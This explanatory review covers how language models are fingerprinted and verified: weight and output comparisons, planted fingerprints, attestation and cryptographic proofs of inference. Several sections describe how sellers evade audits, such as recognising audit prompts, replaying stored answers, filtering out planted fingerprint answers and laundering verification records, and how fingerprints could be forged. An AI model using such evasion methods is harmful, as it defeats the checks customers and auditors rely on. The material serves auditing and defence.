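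Whether training on another model's answers counts as descent depends on the definition. Cisco's definition includes formal distillation, where a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", but excludes ordinary training on text that another model generated. *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to study NVIDIA's Nemotron models, whose ancestry is largely public. Some use weights from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama models, and others only from NVIDIA's own.

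For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue and calculated what share were Qwen models. They did this once by comparing weights with Cisco's tool and once by comparing behaviour, using the token scores that models produced for fixed inputs.

| Origin of the Nemotron models' weights | Qwen share of the most similar models, by weights | Qwen share of the most similar models, by behaviour |
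|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both comparisons put the three groups in the expected order. They differ on the models with NVIDIA's own weights, which resembled Qwen more than the average model did in behaviour but not in weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference. The evidence for this is limited, because each catalogue had only nine or ten models with NVIDIA's own weights, their behavioural shares ranged from 1% to 38%, and the two catalogues contained different models.

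### How well the methods do on LeaFBench

Shao and colleagues built a benchmark, LeaFBench, to test how well fingerprinting methods recognise derived models. They assembled 149 variants, covering 13 techniques, from seven base models in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families, with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. Some techniques, such as fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and distillation, change the weights. Others change only the system prompt, the sampling settings or the retrieved documents. Each method compares 13 source models with all 149 variants, a total of 1,937 pairs, and has to recognise the pairs in which the variant descends from the source.

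The November 2025 version of their paper reports results for eight methods. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) later used the same benchmark in *SetPrint*. Their method makes small spelling changes to a prompt and measures how each model's answers shift. The same spelling change should shift related models' answers in similar ways. Before comparing models, SetPrint subtracts each model's average shift, leaving only the effects specific to each change.

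In the table, the AUC is the chance that a method rates a derived model as closer to the source than an unrelated one. The last column shows the share of derived models found at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Derived models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | Internal numbers while the model reads a text | 0.896 | 63% |
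| Gradient | How the model's weights would change in training | 0.798 | 37% |
| SetPrint | Shifts in answers | 0.776 | 40% |
| TRAP | Answers to specially constructed prompts | 0.712 | 23% |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers | 0.654 | 36% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.632 | 25% |
| SEF | Average meaning of answers | 0.581 | 28% |

The two methods that compare weights directly are nearly perfect, while every method that uses only answers misses more than half of the derived models. Shao and colleagues attribute the success of weight comparison to the enormous number of weights in a model, which makes two independent training runs very unlikely to produce similar values.

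Overall accuracy doesn't show this gap. LLMmap was right 84% of the time, but if the seven families are about equally large, six pairs in seven are unrelated, and a method that called every pair unrelated would be right about 86% of the time.

Fine-tuning weakens answer-based methods far more than a new system prompt does. The AUC of Model Equality Testing was 0.72 for models with a role-playing prompt but 0.51 for fine-tuned models, where HuRef and PDF still reached 0.98. Answer-based methods also did worse when the source was a base model, one not yet trained to follow instructions. TRAP's AUC was 0.89 when the source was the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B and 0.50 when it was the base version. Shao and colleagues think this is because base models give more random answers.

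Weight comparison fails when a model has inherited very few of its weights. *SELF* (2025) tested a newer weight-based method on 65 of the benchmark's models. That method and the others it was compared with all missed dot-v2.7, a merged model that took only a tiny share of its weights from TinyLlama.

HuRef and PDF perfectly separated the distilled models from unrelated ones. That would be surprising if the distilled models had started from random weights, so they probably began as copies of the source model. If so, LeaFBench provides little evidence about models that learned only from another model's outputs.

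### Testing whether two models agree too often

Nikolić and colleagues take account of coincidental resemblance by also comparing the suspect with unrelated models. Their test needs only text:

1. Choose T short random prompts whose next word is hard to predict. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".
2. Send every prompt to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of control models. The controls should have similar abilities to the possible parent but can't be ancestors of the suspect. Record the first token of each answer.
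3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with each of the other models:

   μ = (number of prompts with the same first token) / T.

4. For each control, use a z-test to check whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with that control.
5. Report descent only if the suspect passes all these comparisons after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which makes up for running many tests. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

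Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 37%. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so z is 1.4 and the p-value is 8%, which is too high. With 3,000 prompts, the same difference gives a p-value of 0.8%, which is low enough if the other controls agree with the suspect much less often.

Using more prompts therefore reveals more descendants, but also more small similarities that have other causes. Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections from Hugging Face, one with 100 derived models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and one with 383 smaller ones. On the smaller models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of descendants found from 56% to 77%, but reduced the share of positive verdicts that were correct from 95% to 92%. With 3,000 prompts,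 the method found 89% of the descendants in the collection of larger models and 82% in the collection of smaller ones.

Poor controls do more harm. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than one in ten positive verdicts were right on the second collection, which included specialised models such as medical and programming ones. Two medical models may agree because both learned medicine, and a general-purpose control can't reveal this. Even with good controls, a positive result shows only that two models are unusually alike. It doesn't show which came first, or rule out that both learned from the same data.

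A developer with its own training records can get stronger evidence. The tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) use the order in which the developer's model saw its training documents. If the developer shuffled the documents at random, an independent model can't reflect that order. A link between the order and how well the suspect model has memorized each document is therefore evidence of descent, even without controls. The tests require either a lot of text from the suspect or the retraining of several models. Developers may also be unwilling to disclose their training data to an outside judge, although the order of a subset, such as the Wikipedia articles, could be enough.

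### The space of possible token scores

Token probabilities can reveal something about the weights even when an endpoint keeps them secret. Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the model's last layer, which turns an internal list of h numbers, z, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

s = Wz,

where W is a table of weights with one row per token and h columns. The first Gemma model has 256,000 tokens, but its h is only 2,048. Its 256,000 scores can therefore vary in only 2,048 independent ways.

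A tiny model with three tokens and an h of 2 might have weights that make the third score equal to the sum of the first two. Every set of scores it can produce would then lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. The scores 1, 2 and 3 could have come from this model, but 1, 2 and 5 could not. Another model would almost certainly have a different plane.

The owner keeps a copy of W, collects lists of scores from the suspect model and measures how far they lie from the space of outputs that W can produce. In Yang and Wu's tests with Gemma, the distance was about 0.0001 for Gemma itself and 550,000 for its successor, Gemma 2. When they fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA, the distance stayed near zero if they changed only the attention layers but rose to about 700,000 if they changed the last layer.

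To handle changes to the last layer, a second test counts how many new dimensions the suspect's outputs add to the owner's space. LoRA can change W in only a limited number of independent ways, so it should add few dimensions. With 300 outputs, the models with a fine-tuned last layer added 11 to 22 dimensions, while Gemma 2 added 300, the maximum. Yang and Wu tested only LoRA, and more thorough fine-tuning of the last layer could add many more dimensions.

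A match is strong evidence of shared weights, because two independently trained models would practically never have the same space. Getting the scores is harder, because some endpoints show only the five most likely tokens. If such an endpoint lets users raise the scores of tokens they choose, the owner can push four other tokens into the top five with each request and work out their original probabilities. At this rate, one complete list from Gemma would take 64,000 requests. For the distance test, a sample of 2,400 tokens should also work, since it is larger than h, and would take about 600 requests.

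### Comparing the weights themselves

If the suspect's weights are public, the owner can compare them directly. In April 2026 Cisco released Model Provenance Kit, a free program that does this in two stages. The first stage compares the models' configuration files, which describe features such as the number of layers. If these match closely enough, the program reports a "Confirmed Match" without examining the weights. Otherwise, it calculates five measures:

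- **Relations between embeddings.** An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The program measures the angles between selected embeddings in each model and checks whether the two sets of angles correlate.
- **Lengths of embeddings.** Their distribution reflects how often different words occurred in training.
- **Normalisation layers.** These small layers keep the model's internal numbers within a suitable range, and fine-tuning barely changes them.
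- **Size of the weights in each layer.** The program compares how this rises and falls from the first layer to the last.
- **Weights in corresponding layers.** Independently trained models should show almost no correlation here.

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* combines the five measures into a score between 0 and 1. According to its documentation, a score above 0.75 is a high-confidence match, but not absolute proof. The score leaves out tokenizers because unrelated models often share one, as StableLM and Pythia do.

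Cisco tested the program on 111 pairs of models, and it misjudged four. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports 98.1% precision and 94.6% recall, which correspond to one false alarm and three missed relationships. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers. It also used the same 111 pairs to decide how much weight to give each measure, so the program may be less accurate on new models.

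The first stage could also produce false accusations. Cisco notes that a configuration file can't show whether anyone copied the weights, because many developers use the same building blocks. An independently trained model could still get a "Confirmed Match" if it had the same configuration as another model. In a dispute, the score from the weights is better evidence, and Chang and colleagues used only that score in their Nemotron study.

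Some changes to a model defeat simple comparisons of weights. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) multiply pairs of weight tables from the attention layers and compare properties of the products. These properties stay the same if someone reorders the weights without changing what the model does. The method also looks for the best pairing of layers, so that it can compare models with different numbers of layers. For a version of Llama 2 pruned from 7 billion to 1.3 billion parameters, an older weight comparison gave a similarity of 0, while the new method gave 0.89.

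Closely matching weights are the best evidence that two models share an origin. An owner who alleges copying still needs dated records to show which model came first, but even then a licence may have allowed the copying.

### TRAP: a prompt made for one model

An owner who can see only the suspect's answers can search for a prompt that has an unusual effect on the original model. In TRAP, the owner starts with a request that has many acceptable answers, such as a request for a random number, and picks one answer in advance, such as 314. A program then searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the owner's model answer 314. The search uses the model's gradients, which show how changing the input would affect the probability of that answer. The owner then sends the finished prompt to the suspect and checks whether it answers 314, which an unrelated model is unlikely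 to do.

Fine-tuning can break the effect. TRAP's AUC on LeaFBench was 0.76 for instruction-tuned models but 0.62 for fine-tuned ones. The search is also slow. In a speed test on four models, TRAP took about three hours, while LLMmap took 78 seconds.

A match wouldn't prove ownership either. Xiong, Wu and colleagues point out in *iSeal* that methods like TRAP don't alter the model, so other people with access to it could find their own prompts and claim to own it.

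### Chain & Hash: a planted fingerprint

Planting a fingerprint requires training the model, which an outsider who can only question it can't do. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) of Microsoft describe such a method in *Hey, That’s My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*. It also addresses a weakness of ordinary secret questions. A false claimant could question a model, note some odd answers and pretend to have planted them. Chain & Hash makes this harder by not letting the owner choose which answer goes with which question:

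1. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt".
2. For each question, a program computes a cryptographic hash from that question, the full set of questions and the answer list. A hash is a number that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to predict or steer.
3. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, selects the answer.
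4. The owner fine-tunes the model until it gives each selected answer with a probability of at least 90%. The training also includes ordinary questions, so that the model's other answers stay the same.
5. To check a suspect, the owner sends it the ten questions. Two correct answers are enough for a match.

Russinovich and colleagues found that models without the fingerprint gave a selected answer less than once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, the chance of two or more matches in ten is

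1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.0045%.

The low threshold helps the fingerprint survive later changes. If fine-tuning cut the probability of each correct answer from 90% to 30%, the model would still match 85% of the time. In the researchers' tests, the fingerprint weakened under heavy fine-tuning but persisted in most cases.

However, the same threshold helps forgers. A forger could record a model's ordinary answers to ten questions, put them on the answer list, and keep reordering the list until the hashes assign two of the questions their recorded answers. Each reordering would have about a 0.07% chance of working, so the forger would need about 1,500 tries on average, which a computer could make almost instantly. A judge could prevent this by requiring more matches, or by asking for proof that the owner fixed the questions and the list before the model's release.

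Several companies may have planted fingerprints in the same line of models. Suppose company A publishes a fingerprinted model, company B fine-tunes it and adds its own fingerprint, and company C copies B's version. A and B can both find their fingerprints in C's model. A can also find its fingerprint in B's version, but B can't find its own in A's original. Russinovich and colleagues would therefore recognise A as the original owner.

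A valid planted fingerprint is better evidence of ownership than a TRAP prompt because it links the model to someone who trained one of its ancestors. But to use the fingerprint in court, the owner has to disclose at least one question and its answer. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could help a copier remove the fingerprint.

### Public disputes

In the Stanford case, fingerprinting helped show that Llama3-V was copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Wang and colleagues cite the case as an example of developers falsely claiming to have trained a model from scratch.

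Shao and colleagues mention a less settled case, involving a well-known open mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parts for each token) that they don't name. Two studies of its weights suggested that its developers had built it from Qwen-2.5, though Shao and colleagues say only that it "may have been developed" from that model. One study introduced the method that LeaFBench calls PDF, which measures how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and compares the pattern across layers. The other looked for a mathematical transformation that turns one model's weights into the other's, and calculated how likely such a close fit would be by chance. The second study's evidence is more specific, since similar training settings might also produce similar variation across layers.

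Cisco and Help Net Security both report that Cursor built its programming model, Composer 2, partly on Kimi 2.5, a model from a Chinese startup. They cite it as an example of how companies combine other developers' models, and neither presents fingerprint evidence or accuses Cursor of breaking a licence. Building on another company's model isn't misconduct in itself. NVIDIA, for example, openly documents which Nemotron models use Qwen weights.

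Chang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as a reason to investigate. Under the rules they follow, similarity alone can't establish that one model was built from another. The evidence must include official documentation that names the parent model and describes how the developer used it, verification of the saved weights, or an authoritative third-party analysis.

### Traces of the chips

In November 2026 the research group UnemploymentLabs reported that weights retain traces of the chips that set their starting values. According to the technology news site Tom's Hardware, software fills a model with pseudo-random numbers before training and divides this work among the chip's processing units. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 of these units and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so their patterns differ. The researchers repeated the process and found that Blackwell patterns matched the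 published weights of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1, MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-Flash. The match disappeared when they changed the number of units. The US restricts exports of these chips to China, but the finding doesn't show where the chips were, how the developers got access or whether anyone broke the rules. Renting such chips abroad appears to be legal for Chinese companies. Later training could also have used different chips, since the traces come only from those that set the starting values. A model built from another's weights would presumably inherit the traces of the original's chips.

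## Hiding a model's identity, cheating an audit, and cryptographic proof

A company that hides which model its application runs protects the application from attackers, but also prevents customers and auditors from checking the model. Attackers and auditors both send prompts and compare the answers, so a defence against one also works against the other. Dishonest sellers can use much the same methods to hide that they have substituted a different model. Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs can check a model without recognising how it answers, but only if the provider takes part.

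### Disguising the answers to probes

Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence against LLMmap, their tool for identifying a release from its answers to eight probes. They assumed that the defender knows what kinds of probes the attacker uses. Even then, blocking the exact probes would achieve little, because the attacker can reword them. The defence therefore reads the model's answers instead of the prompts, and flags two kinds:

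- Answers that name the model or its developer usually come from questions about identity.
- Answers with a stock refusal phrase, such as "I cannot provide", usually come from harmful requests.

The probes behind these answers were the most useful to LLMmap and the easiest to detect. The application replaces each flagged answer before the user sees it. One version of the defence always substitutes "I cannot answar that.", and the other substitutes the answer that a random model from the 42 in the study gives to the same prompt.

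Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random model worked better because another model's answer points LLMmap to the wrong release, while a fixed sentence only removes information.

This could be a serious setback for an attacker. If an attack works 80% of the time on the release it was made for and 20% of the time on others, halving LLMmap's 81% accuracy lowers the attacker's overall success rate from 69% to 44%.

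However, when Pasquini and colleagues replaced the questions about identity and the harmful requests with other kinds of probe, LLMmap was about as accurate as it had been without the defence. Everyday requests also work, although LLMmap needs more of them. An attacker could retrain LLMmap on a new random set of everyday requests, which the defender could not tell from ordinary customers' messages.

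Operating systems are easier to disguise than language models. Their developers could in theory agree on how to handle the details that internet standards leave open, which would remove the fingerprint without changing what the systems do. A language model's fingerprint is part of the answers that people use it for. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that a practical defence is unlikely to both hide a model completely and keep it useful.

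### What the defence costs users

The filter also affects people who aren't attacking anything. A travel assistant built on one of Google's models would trigger it by recommending Google Maps. The user would then get a useless sentence or an answer from a random model. A random model could also comply with a harmful request that the original model had refused. The company would also have to run or pay for a collection of models.

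Hiding the model from more kinds of probe would do more harm to the application's answers. LLMmap's probes also include questions with an expected answer, such as whether climate change is real. To hide the differences between models on these questions, the application would have to stop answering them properly. Pasquini and colleagues warn that this would largely undo the training that shaped those answers.

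An auditor who ran LLMmap on a defended application would probably identify the wrong model, and might accuse an honest company of substitution. The company could tell the auditor in confidence which release it uses, but the auditor would still need a way to check that claim.

### How a seller can evade an audit

A dishonest seller has many ways to save money besides serving a smaller model. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists the most realistic ones. A seller can skip some of the model's layers, drop the earlier part of a long conversation, reduce the reasoning effort, or return a stored answer to a similar request. It can also let a small model draft the text without having the large model check it. Song argues that customers can't detect any of these shortcuts from the text alone if the seller uses them rarely enough.

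The seller can also cheat by recognising the audit's prompts. Some tests always use the same ones, such as the single letter "x" in log-probability tracking or LLMmap's eight published probes. A seller that recognises these prompts can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. It could even store the real model's answers and replay them, which would cost almost nothing.

Replaying stored answers can expose the seller if the test relies on variation. B3IT, for example, uses prompts for which two tokens are about equally likely, so it reports a change if the seller returns the same token every time. Tests that use ordinary prompts, such as the rank-based uniformity test and API-TAIL, are harder for the seller to recognise.

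Providers can also withhold the data that a test needs. Most endpoints on OpenRouter don't return log probabilities, which rules out tests that rely on them. Rules about answer length can also disrupt tests. When OpenAI set its 16-token minimum for GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter in September 2025, a monitor that asked for one token stopped working until its operator changed the request. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to block audits.

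Tests that compare texts are also harder to apply to AI agents, which often act by calling tools instead of writing to the user. *AgentProv* (2026), from CISPA, points out that many systems discard the model's text when it calls a tool and pass on only the structured action, which leaves no text to compare. System prompts added by the provider can also change the text enough to make an honest provider fail the test. AgentProv's probes therefore examine how the model uses tools.

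### Why meeting a substitute is not detecting it

Suppose a seller sends a random 10% of requests to a cheaper model. The chance that n independent requests all reach the right model is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of meeting the substitute at least once is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

This probability first exceeds 95% at n = 29. An auditor who sends 29 requests has therefore probably received at least one answer from the substitute, but doesn't know which, and the right model might have given the same answer.

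In the earlier example, release A answers a probe "yes" 90% of the time and release B 60% of the time. If B handles 10% of the requests, the overall rate of "yes" falls from 90% to 87%. In 29 answers, that is a difference of less than one "yes" on average. To tell the two rates apart with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, the auditor needs about 1,200 answers. If B answered "yes" only 10% of the time, the overall rate would fall to 82%, and about 200 answers would be enough. Twenty-nine would be enough only if A always gave one answer and B never gave it.

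The same arithmetic helps explain why KBF, which uses questions about obscure facts, often misses partial substitution. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it kept 224 questions and would flag a seller if at least 16 answers differed from the stored ones. Suppose the seller sends 10% of the questions to a substitute whose answers differ 40% of the time, while the real model's own answers differ 1.3% of the time. The auditor would then expect about 12 differences, and the seller would usually pass. API-TAIL does better because it looks for a few very odd answers instead of a change in the total.

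A seller that doesn't substitute at random is even harder to catch. If it recognises half of the auditor's requests and answers those with the advertised model, the auditor reaches the substitute in only 5% of requests and needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. If the seller uses the cheaper model only when its servers are busy, an auditor who tests at night may never reach it. Audit requests should therefore look like normal use and be spread over the day.

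### Removing or forging a fingerprint

A company that copies a model has reasons to disguise it, but most tests of whether fingerprints survive don't include anyone trying to remove them. The variants in LeaFBench, for example, came from standard techniques such as fine-tuning and merging, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a fingerprint survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

Attempts to disguise a model have had mixed results. Small changes to pictures made the image generators harder to identify, but when researchers told AI agents to give false names, the agents' writing still helped identify the model.

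A copier who offers a model only through an endpoint can filter its answers without touching the weights. This threatens planted fingerprints such as Chain & Hash, where the owner asks ten secret questions and needs at least two of the planted answers. Suppose the model gives each planted answer 90% of the time and the copier's filter blocks nine out of ten of them. The owner then receives the planted answer to any given question 9% of the time, and gets two or more matches only 23% of the time.

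If the filter's misses are random, asking each question five times raises the owner's chance of finding the fingerprint to 94%, while the chance of a false match with an unrelated model is still only about 0.1%. But if the filter always stops the same answers, repeating the questions doesn't help.

A seller can easily pass one model off as another if the auditor only asks for the model's name, because a system prompt can supply it. Imitating the other model's general style takes training. Fine-tuning two different models on the same ChatGPT dialogues made them hard to tell apart, so a seller could probably train a cheap model to resemble an expensive one on everyday questions. It would be harder to make the cheap model also match the expensive one's right and wrong answers about obscure facts.

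### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, which the machine's owner can't read or alter. In a procedure called attestation, the chip computes a cryptographic hash of the program when it starts and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The customer's software then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

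Attesting the program doesn't by itself show which weights it loads. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in enclaves, describes a system called Modelwrap that does show this. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value computed from them that different weights would practically never produce. A second mechanism binds the server to that commitment, and the customer's software checks this on each request. If the model is public, anyone can compute the commitment from the published weights and confirm that it belongs to the named model.

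With this approach, the model runs at close to its normal speed, and the customer doesn't need a copy of it. Providers may want enclaves for other reasons. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents related tools as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

Attestation requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller. Song objects that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing. Attestation also requires graphics chips that support it, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. It doesn't cover anything outside the sealed area, or enclave, such as a separate program that rewrites the answers on their way to the customer. To rule that out, the encrypted connection has to run all the way into the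 enclave.

### TOPLOC: a short record of the model's internal numbers

An auditor who has the weights can also check a provider by repeating part of its computation. *TOPLOC*, from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, has the provider keep a compact record of the model's internal numbers while it writes an answer. The auditor then runs the same model on the finished text and checks whether the internal numbers agree with the record.

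TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar inputs similar hashes. The auditor can therefore accept small differences from rounding and still notice the larger ones that a different model or prompt causes. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when any input changes. Two computers running the same model on the same prompt round differently, so their ordinary hashes would almost never match.

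TOPLOC's record takes 258 bytes for 32 tokens, or about eight bytes per token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces a list of 4,096 internal numbers at each token, and each number takes two bytes, so storing the full lists for 32 tokens would take 262,144 bytes. Checking is faster than writing the answer, because the auditor already has the whole text and can process its tokens together instead of one at a time.

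In its own tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of graphics chip. Many text-based tests can't reliably detect changes in precision.

The record shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A seller could write the answer with a cheap model, then run the right model once over the finished text to produce a valid record. Song calls this laundering. It saves money because processing a finished text costs less than writing one. To detect it, the auditor also has to check how the seller chose each token.

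### Token-DiFR: repeating the random draws

Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens directly. Sampling software calculates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed, the prompt and the weights can repeat the draws and work out which tokens an honest provider would have produced.

One simple way to draw a token is to divide the range from 0 to 1 according to the tokens' probabilities and see where a random number falls. Release A, which answers "yes" 90% of the time, picks "yes" if the number is below 0.9 and "no" otherwise. Release B picks "yes" only below 0.6. If the seed gives 0.75, A should answer "yes", so a "no" is evidence of substitution. Without the seed, a "no" would be weaker evidence, because A answers "no" 10% of the time.

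With the same random numbers, A and B give different answers when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.9, which is 30% of the time. Two honest copies of A disagree only when rounding moves a number across a boundary. If that happened 2% of the time, an auditor testing B would need about eight answers on average to reach odds of 100 to 1, instead of about 15 without the seed. Each token in a long answer provides such a comparison.

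The provider has to reveal the seed and must not be free to choose it afterwards, or it could try many seeds and report one that fits the answer. The auditor also needs the full prompt, including any hidden system prompt. Song points out that customers of a closed model never have the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Rerunning a closed model is therefore practical mainly for its developer or an outside evaluator with special access. If the provider changes only a few tokens, the mismatches may be no more common than those from rounding.

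### How FlashProve proves an answer

A cryptographic proof can let customers check a closed model without seeing its weights. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that customers today can't tell whether a routing service has swapped the model to save money or whether an attacker has altered the answer.

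FlashProve produces a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation was done correctly. The "zk" stands for "zero-knowledge", which means the proof doesn't reveal the secret data used in the computation.

A classic example shows why checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two tables A and B, each with n rows and n columns. Calculating the product in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

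A(Br) = Cr.

This takes only 3n² multiplications. For n = 4,096, that is about 1,400 times less work, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass. FlashProve's proof system is much more complex, because the customer never sees the weights, but it also relies on checks at random points.

FlashProve works in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model and answers the customer's request.
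3. It generates a proof that the committed weights lead from the prompt to the answer.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. If the text didn't come from the committed model, the check fails.

Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements:

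| Stage | Who does it | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | Provider, once for about 16 million requests | 39 minutes | 6.5 MB |
| Proving a 1,024-token request | Provider | About 9 seconds on one H100 graphics chip, at 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB |
| Checking the proof | Customer | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one | – |

The customer doesn't need a graphics chip, but the provider has to do far more work than it takes to run the model. Proving a million such requests a day would take about 108 H100 chips running constantly just for the proofs, which would total nearly 19 terabytes a day.

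Anthropic puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the graphics-chip time that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs for the same text. Ticong writes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this figure is based on the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. Writing an answer takes longer per token, so the overhead should be a smaller multiple of that time. The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, but checking every token of the reply did not measurably change the speed.

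Earlier systems were much slower. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's speed, the same task would take about nine seconds. In a talk described in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois said that progress over the past two years makes real-time proofs for leading models increasingly plausible.

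### The gap between the proof and ordinary serving

FlashProve proves the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, with greedy decoding instead of random sampling. Most providers don't run this version. FlashProve needs it because its checks require exact equality, while ordinary servers use floating-point numbers and round after each operation.

The whole-number version gives similar but not identical answers. Ticong reports that Anthropic's technical documentation compares it with 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point servers, none of which matched its top choice at every token. The two versions could still agree on most tokens, because a single different token is enough to spoil a match. If they agreed on 97% of tokens, a 200-token reply would match throughout only about 0.2% of the time.

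A provider could solve this by serving customers the whole-number version, but that model differs slightly from the usual one. FlashProve also offers a looser check that allows tokens other than the top choice. It rejects fewer honest answers, but gives a weaker guarantee about how the provider chose them.

Infobae lists further limits. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than most real conversations use. The proof hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

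The software also has to be correct. Anthropic proved the protocol's main security properties in the proof language Lean and wrote a slow reference checker in it. The fast checker that customers would use has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code describe exactly the same system, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic has published the code as an unmaintained research project and hasn't announced plans to use it for Claude.

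Even a perfect proof establishes only that an answer came from the committed weights, not that those weights belong to the advertised model. For a public model, a customer can check whether they do by computing the commitment from the published weights. For a closed model, customers can confirm that their answers all come from the same weights. They can also confirm that an outside evaluator tested those weights, if the evaluator checked its answers against the same commitment.

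### Proving a random sample of the work

Song's FlashProve-Next, published later in November 2026, is designed to remove the gap with ordinary serving. The provider runs its normal software and records intermediate results. After the answer finishes, a separate program proves that a random sample of the steps was correct, allowing for normal rounding at each step. The commitment also covers the sampling rule and any system prompt, which can stay secret.

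If a share σ of the work on an answer is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

The default setting is designed to catch answers in which at least half of the work is wrong, and uses 105 samples of each of three kinds. The chance that 105 samples all miss is then 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. This many samples are needed because a cheating provider could generate proofs privately until one passes. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which would give the provider about a 1 in 2⁴¹ chance of success.

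Whether this method catches partial substitution depends on what the seller replaces. If the seller sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, nearly all the work on those requests is wrong, so it can't produce valid proofs for them. If it replaces 10% of the tokens in every answer, it stays below the threshold and passes every time. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and requires about 6.6 times as much proving work.

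Some shortcuts change a model's outputs too little for any threshold to distinguish them from rounding. A model reading a long text gives most of its attention to a few parts, so a provider could skip the parts with almost no influence. In Song's test with Qwen3-4B, this could save up to 34% to 55% of the computation on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens when the check covered only the outputs.

The prototype raised no false alarms in tests on more than 3.8 million pieces of honest computation from five models. But a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song hasn't yet proved that the faster form of the system keeps everything secret.

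### Proving the model without naming it

These proofs could help a company hide its model's identity and still be audited. The company could tell an auditor privately which release its application runs, and the auditor could confirm that the public commitment matches that release. Customers could then check each answer against the commitment without learning the model's name.

However, the commitment must not reveal the model's name. If it depended only on the weights, an attacker could compute the commitments of popular public models and look for a match. Including a secret random number in the calculation prevents this. FlashProve would still reveal the architecture, which could narrow the possible models to a few.

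The attacker could also ignore the proof and fingerprint the application from its answers, because a commitment that keeps the weights secret doesn't hide how the model writes.
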